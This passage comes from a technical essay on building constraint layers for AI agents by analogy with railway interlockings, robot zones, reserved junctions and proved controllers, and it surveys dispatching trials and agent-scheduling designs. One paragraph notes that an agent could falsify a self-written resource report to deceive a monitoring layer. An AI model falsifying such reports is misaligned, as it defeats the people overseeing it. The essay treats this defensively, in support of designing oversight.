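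| An agent has finished and released its files | Ask the operating system whether any of its programs still has them open |
| A tool only reads data | Run it on a copy and check whether anything has changed |

Anthropic now wants its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also tells them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the configuration is wrong, while a claim would then be false and may mislead the model.

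The tests need a source of information that the agents cannot alter. Athar and colleagues point out that fail-safe design assumes random faults, while an attacker can supply plausible but false data. If the layer measures disk use by reading a report that an agent writes, the agent can falsify the report to match the record.

When the record and the measurement disagree, the layer should stop granting claims on that resource and call a person, without assuming that either is right. It can keep granting claims on other resources. At Altheim, the safe response to an occupied section with no train number was to leave it blocked until somebody found out what was in it.

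## Vehicles and dispatching software that already work behind fixed limits

Constraint layers for language-model agents are mostly prototypes, but other autonomous machines already share space under fixed limits. Software helps decide the order of trains, but the interlocking can still block their movements. Factory robots wait for permission to enter an area, and researchers have designed road junctions where cars reserve a path across. Comparing these settings helps show where a similar layer would suit software agents.

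### Dispatching advice on German railways

DB InfraGO, which runs most of the German rail network, uses a program called ADA-PMB to suggest which train should go first and on which track. Zieger and Richta (2025), in *DB InfraGO’s Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*, describe how it works:

1. It takes a snapshot of the tracks, the timetable, the trains' positions and the routes the interlocking has already set.
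2. For trains whose previous plan no longer fits, a machine-learning program guesses a speed profile.
3. A mathematical solver uses these guesses as hints and has 60 seconds to find the plan with the least delay. ADA-PMB discards any plan that may be more than 10% worse than the best possible one.
4. It compares the plan with the current traffic, since trains have moved during the calculation, and then displays its recommendations.

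A bad guess in step 2 can slow the solver down, but it cannot relax the rules a plan must satisfy. DB InfraGO decided against relying on machine learning alone because the company has to treat all train operators equally, and a learned program's choices are hard to explain.

A dispatcher who agrees with a recommendation telephones the signaller, who checks that it is safe and carries it out. Either of them can reject the recommendation. Zieger and Richta admit that staff miss recommendations because of these calls when traffic is worst. Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB* reports that the company plans to replace the calls with digital messages by the end of 2027.

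In 2025 the program covered six areas with between 500 and 2,200 train journeys a day. Richta (2025) examined its advice on merging trains around Frankfurt and Hanau. Staff followed 7,183 recommendations and did not follow 3,048. Trains that ran as recommended gained an average of about 100 seconds against the timetable, though the effect varied widely between locations. Part of the gain may be due to selection, because staff may have rejected the advice in harder cases.

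The interlocking does not judge the advice, and would accept a plan that delayed every train.

### Trials of more automatic dispatching

Europe's Rail's *Real Time Intelligence* (2026) presents results from a European research programme that demonstrated them in May 2026. Several of the systems go further than giving advice:

| Country | Method | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Search software resolves conflicts automatically | Simulation | Up to 79 trains in under 10 seconds |
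| Spain | One language model proposes a solution, another criticises it, and a person approves it | Test environment | A solution in under a minute |
| France | An optimiser reorders and reroutes trains | Two simulated areas, including Paris Saint-Lazare | Delays 50–60% lower on average than under the original plan |
| Sweden | Learned estimates of running times feed an optimiser | Real trains and a real traffic controller | Smoother running for trains that followed the plan |
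| Czech Republic | Traffic software exchanges updates with an automatic train | Real line, with staff aboard but no driver | Communication worked during simulated disturbances |

The Austrian system shows the dispatcher a countdown and then applies its own solution unless the dispatcher steps in. This is reasonable for dispatching because the interlocking can still block unsafe commands, but it would be dangerous for an interlocking to clear signals this way. Similarly, a scheduler for software agents could act without approval if a separate layer blocked harmful actions.

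Automation does not always reduce people's work, though. In a Dutch simulation with 28 operators, linking traffic software to automatic trains increased the traffic controllers' workload. Europe's Rail blames poorly matched working procedures and too little decision support.

Some researchers let a learned program make a separate decision for each train. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Towards a Holistic Traffic Management System with Multi-Agent AI* (2025) reports a 94% success rate in a simulation of the network around Magdeburg, with up to 41 trains and less than 30 seconds of computing. It says classical methods need over an hour for 35 trains, but the Austrian software, which also uses search and heuristics, handled 79 trains in seconds. The two simulations may differ in detail, so these times don't show which approach is faster. A 94% success rate would be unacceptable for an interlocking,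 but the learned program could be useful as a planner behind one if staff had another plan to fall back on.

### Flatland

Much of the research on learned dispatching uses Flatland, a simplified railway on a grid developed by Swiss Federal Railways and the company AIcrowd. *Flatland-RL* (Mohanty, Nygren and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as a quick way to test new methods. Each train is an agent that can go forward, turn, stop or do nothing. The simulator stops trains that would enter the same cell, so in effect it supplies the interlocking, but the agents can still cause delays and deadlocks. Adalat and colleagues put shields around learning agents in Flatland to enforce the rule that no train is ever deadlocked.

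Classical planning won the first large contest, according to *Flatland Competition 2020* (2021). *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve the learned methods by training one program to decide when a train departs and another to choose its path. A single program gets little practice at departures, because each train departs only once but requires many decisions along the way.

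With 80 trains, about half reached their destinations and at most 5% ended in deadlock. Many of the others never set off, because the departure program had learned to hold trains back when the network was crowded. This is sensible, but it makes the low deadlock rate less impressive. The test was also unusually hard because all trains ran at the same speed, so about 64 of them competed for track at once. Castagna and colleagues assume perfect communication and leave safety out of their model.

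Reservations worked well without any learning in a smaller test. *Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching in flatland* (Ließner, Renold and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which trains negotiate for short stretches of track ahead, with fixed rules for settling conflicts and a guarantee that no train waits forever. The system got every train through in all five scenarios, while the baseline deadlocked in each. Beating that baseline means little, because it was a deliberate stress test. In a more useful comparison between two versions of the system, serving requests in order of arrival finished sooner in the four hard scenarios than a more elaborate ranking and was just as robust. Someone building a similar layer for AI agents could therefore start with a plain queue and add priorities only if measurements show that they help.

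### Robots that wait for a zone

Factories and warehouses often run robots from several manufacturers under one central program, called fleet control. VDA 5050 is a German standard for the messages between fleet control and the robots. VDA, the car industry association that helped write it, says version 3.0 adds zones for robots that choose their own paths, including closed zones and one-way zones. The Robot Report also describes areas that a robot may enter only with fleet control's permission. The standard, VDA (2026), includes a request-and-response mechanism and a way for robots to share their planned paths.

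Elsewhere, the robots find their own routes between the points they have to visit, so fleet control only needs to list the places where they could get in each other's way, such as a narrow aisle, rather than every path they might take.

Zone size strongly affects how many robots can use an aisle. Suppose a one-way aisle is 12 metres long, robots travel at 1.5 metres per second, and releasing the zone and granting it again takes two seconds. Ignoring the robot's own length, each robot holds the aisle for 8 + 2 = 10 seconds, so at most 360 can pass in an hour. Splitting the aisle into two zones cuts this to 4 + 2 = 6 seconds per zone and raises the limit to 600. The same split would be a mistake in a two-way aisle, because two robots could enter from opposite ends, each take one half, and block each other in the middle. A builder who splits an agent's claim into smaller ones has to check whether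 agents could block each other in the same way.

It is too early to judge the new zones by results. In VDA's announcement, a representative of the engineering association VDMA said it was keen to see how the standard would perform in practice. Learned planning for robots has more data behind it. *DeepFleet* (2025) describes models that Amazon trained on the movements of hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots to help with coordination and planning. Such models could suggest better routes without the power to admit a robot to a zone.

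A zone also does not prevent a robot from hitting a person who steps into the aisle, a fallen box, or a forklift that fleet control cannot detect, so each robot still needs its own sensors and brakes.

### Cars that reserve a junction

In 2004 Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas, proposed replacing traffic lights with reservations. Their system divides a junction into small tiles. An approaching car sends its expected arrival time, speed, direction and size. The junction's software then simulates the car's path and grants the request only if no tile is taken at the moment the car would be on it:

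grant ⟺ for every time t, tiles(car, t) ∩ reserved(t) = ∅

A car may not enter the intersection without a reservation. If its request is refused, it slows down and sends another. In Dresner and Stone's simulation, where computers drove all the cars, the system performed two to three hundred times better than traffic lights, measured by delay. In 2008 they extended the design to emergency vehicles and to human drivers, who still follow lights.

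Later work found that the advantage depends on the traffic. Levin, Boyles and Patel (2016) constructed cases in which granting reservations in order of arrival caused more delay than traffic lights. For example, cars from a side street can repeatedly interrupt heavy main-road traffic that a traffic light would have kept moving.

Unlike a railway route, these reservations are for particular moments, so they are safe only if the car arrives on time. At 15 metres per second, a car that is half a second late is 7.5 metres out of place, which is more than its own length. The software can reserve extra time around each car, but then fewer cars can cross. AI agents need the railway version, which holds the route until the train has passed. Nobody can predict to within a few seconds how long a language model will take, so a booking from 2:00 to 2:05 would often expire before the agent finished.

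The junction's software cannot stop a car with failed brakes or a pedestrian who walks into the road, and it works only if cars obey its refusals.

### A checked controller around a learned one

Zones and reservations decide who may enter. Inside its permitted space, a vehicle may still have a learned program choosing its speed. Engineers can put a small, proved controller around that program, which is the same idea as a shield. For a train, the check could be whether it could still stop in time after following the learned program for one more control cycle:

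vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)² / 2b ≤ d

Here v is the train's speed, a the acceleration the learned program proposes, τ the cycle length, b the braking rate and d the distance to the red signal. If the proposal fails the test, the controller brakes instead.

A train is travelling at 100 km/h, 810 metres from a signal. It can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared, and its controller checks each action on a one-second cycle. If the train holds its speed for the next second and then brakes, it needs 799 metres to stop, so the controller allows it. If it accelerates at 0.3 metres per second squared for that second instead, it needs 816 metres, so the controller refuses. The proof covers any learned program, however bad, because it relies only on the controller's test and the brakes.

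*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) puts a fully proved controller around a neural network that drives a car straight along a highway. The proof holds for any choice of the model's parameters, such as braking strength, so engineers can reuse it for other vehicles. Safety still depends on using the real values. If wet leaves halve a train's braking rate, a check that uses the dry rate will allow speeds from which the train cannot stop in time.

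In railway work, a language model has also drafted material for a formal tool to check. Lecomte and Germain (2026), in *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, worked on the data behind ETCS, the European standard for automatic train protection. Wrong data can be dangerous even if the software is correct. They cite a 2019 case in which a French high-speed train ran through a set of points at 165 km/h, where the limit was 100 km/h.

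Claude wrote 82 rules for checking a railway's data, such as a minimum distance of five metres between neighbouring track beacons in a group. A formal solver applies the rules to the data, and people review everything Claude writes. The tools have rejected a scenario that Claude wrote in the correct format but with an illegal meaning. So far the rules cover 22 of the 43 official requirements that this method can test.

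The solver cannot tell whether a rule matches the official requirement. For that, the main protection is human review, which was still in progress.

### Five conditions compared

Railways, robot zones and reserved junctions owe much of their reliability to five conditions. Software agents meet them to very different degrees:

| Condition | Railway | Robot zones | Reserved junction | Agents on a compute cluster | Agents trading between companies |
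|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known map | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Machines yes, dependencies partly | Own accounts only |
| Reliable sensing | Yes, with rare exceptions | For connected robots | Only if cars report accurately | For programs and memory | Poor for the other company |
| Safe way to stop | Nearly always | Usually | Before entering | Usually, after saving | Before making an offer |
| One authority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
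| Slow change | Yes | Fairly | Layout yes, traffic no | Hardware yes, software no | No |

### Agents on a compute cluster

A builder can copy the interlocking fairly closely in a compute cluster, a group of machines that receive jobs from a scheduler. The scheduler already has a list of the machines and can add up the claims on each one, and the operating system reports when a program has ended. Agents must have no direct login to the machines, so that every job goes through the scheduler (complete mediation).

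Before stopping a job, the layer should ask it to save its progress, and keep its claim in place until it has. If a training job on eight graphics cards saves every 30 minutes, stopping it at a random moment loses 15 minutes of work on average, or two card-hours in total. By default, Kubernetes forces a program to stop if it is still running 30 seconds after being asked to stop, so the builder has to raise that limit if saving takes two minutes.

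The comparison is weakest for shared data and software, because people change them daily and the scheduler may not know which jobs rely on them. The builder can protect each job from these changes by giving it a fixed copy of both when it starts. The copies take extra storage, and the results may be slightly out of date.

### Agents trading between companies

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agents negotiate with agents from several suppliers. Nobody has authority over all of them, and each company sees only its own records. A supplier's agent can promise the same stock to two buyers, and the manufacturer's layer cannot detect this. An interlocking therefore cannot cover the whole negotiation.

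The manufacturer can still control its own commitments. The layer should reserve money when an agent makes an offer, as an interlocking locks a route before the train arrives. If the manufacturer has $100,000 to spend and three agents each try to offer $40,000 to a different supplier, the layer would block the third offer. If it counted only completed purchases, all three offers could go out and be accepted, committing the manufacturer to $120,000.

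Withdrawing an offer creates the same problem as cancelling a green signal, because the supplier may have accepted before the withdrawal arrives. The money should stay reserved until the supplier confirms the withdrawal or the offer expires, so every offer needs an expiry date. Only the layer should be able to sign contracts or release payments.

To protect both sides, the companies need a third party they both accept, such as a marketplace that holds the buyer's payment until the goods arrive. This creates a single authority, but only over the exchange. The marketplace can confirm delivery much more easily than it can judge whether the price was fair or the goods were what the buyer's agent thought it was buying.
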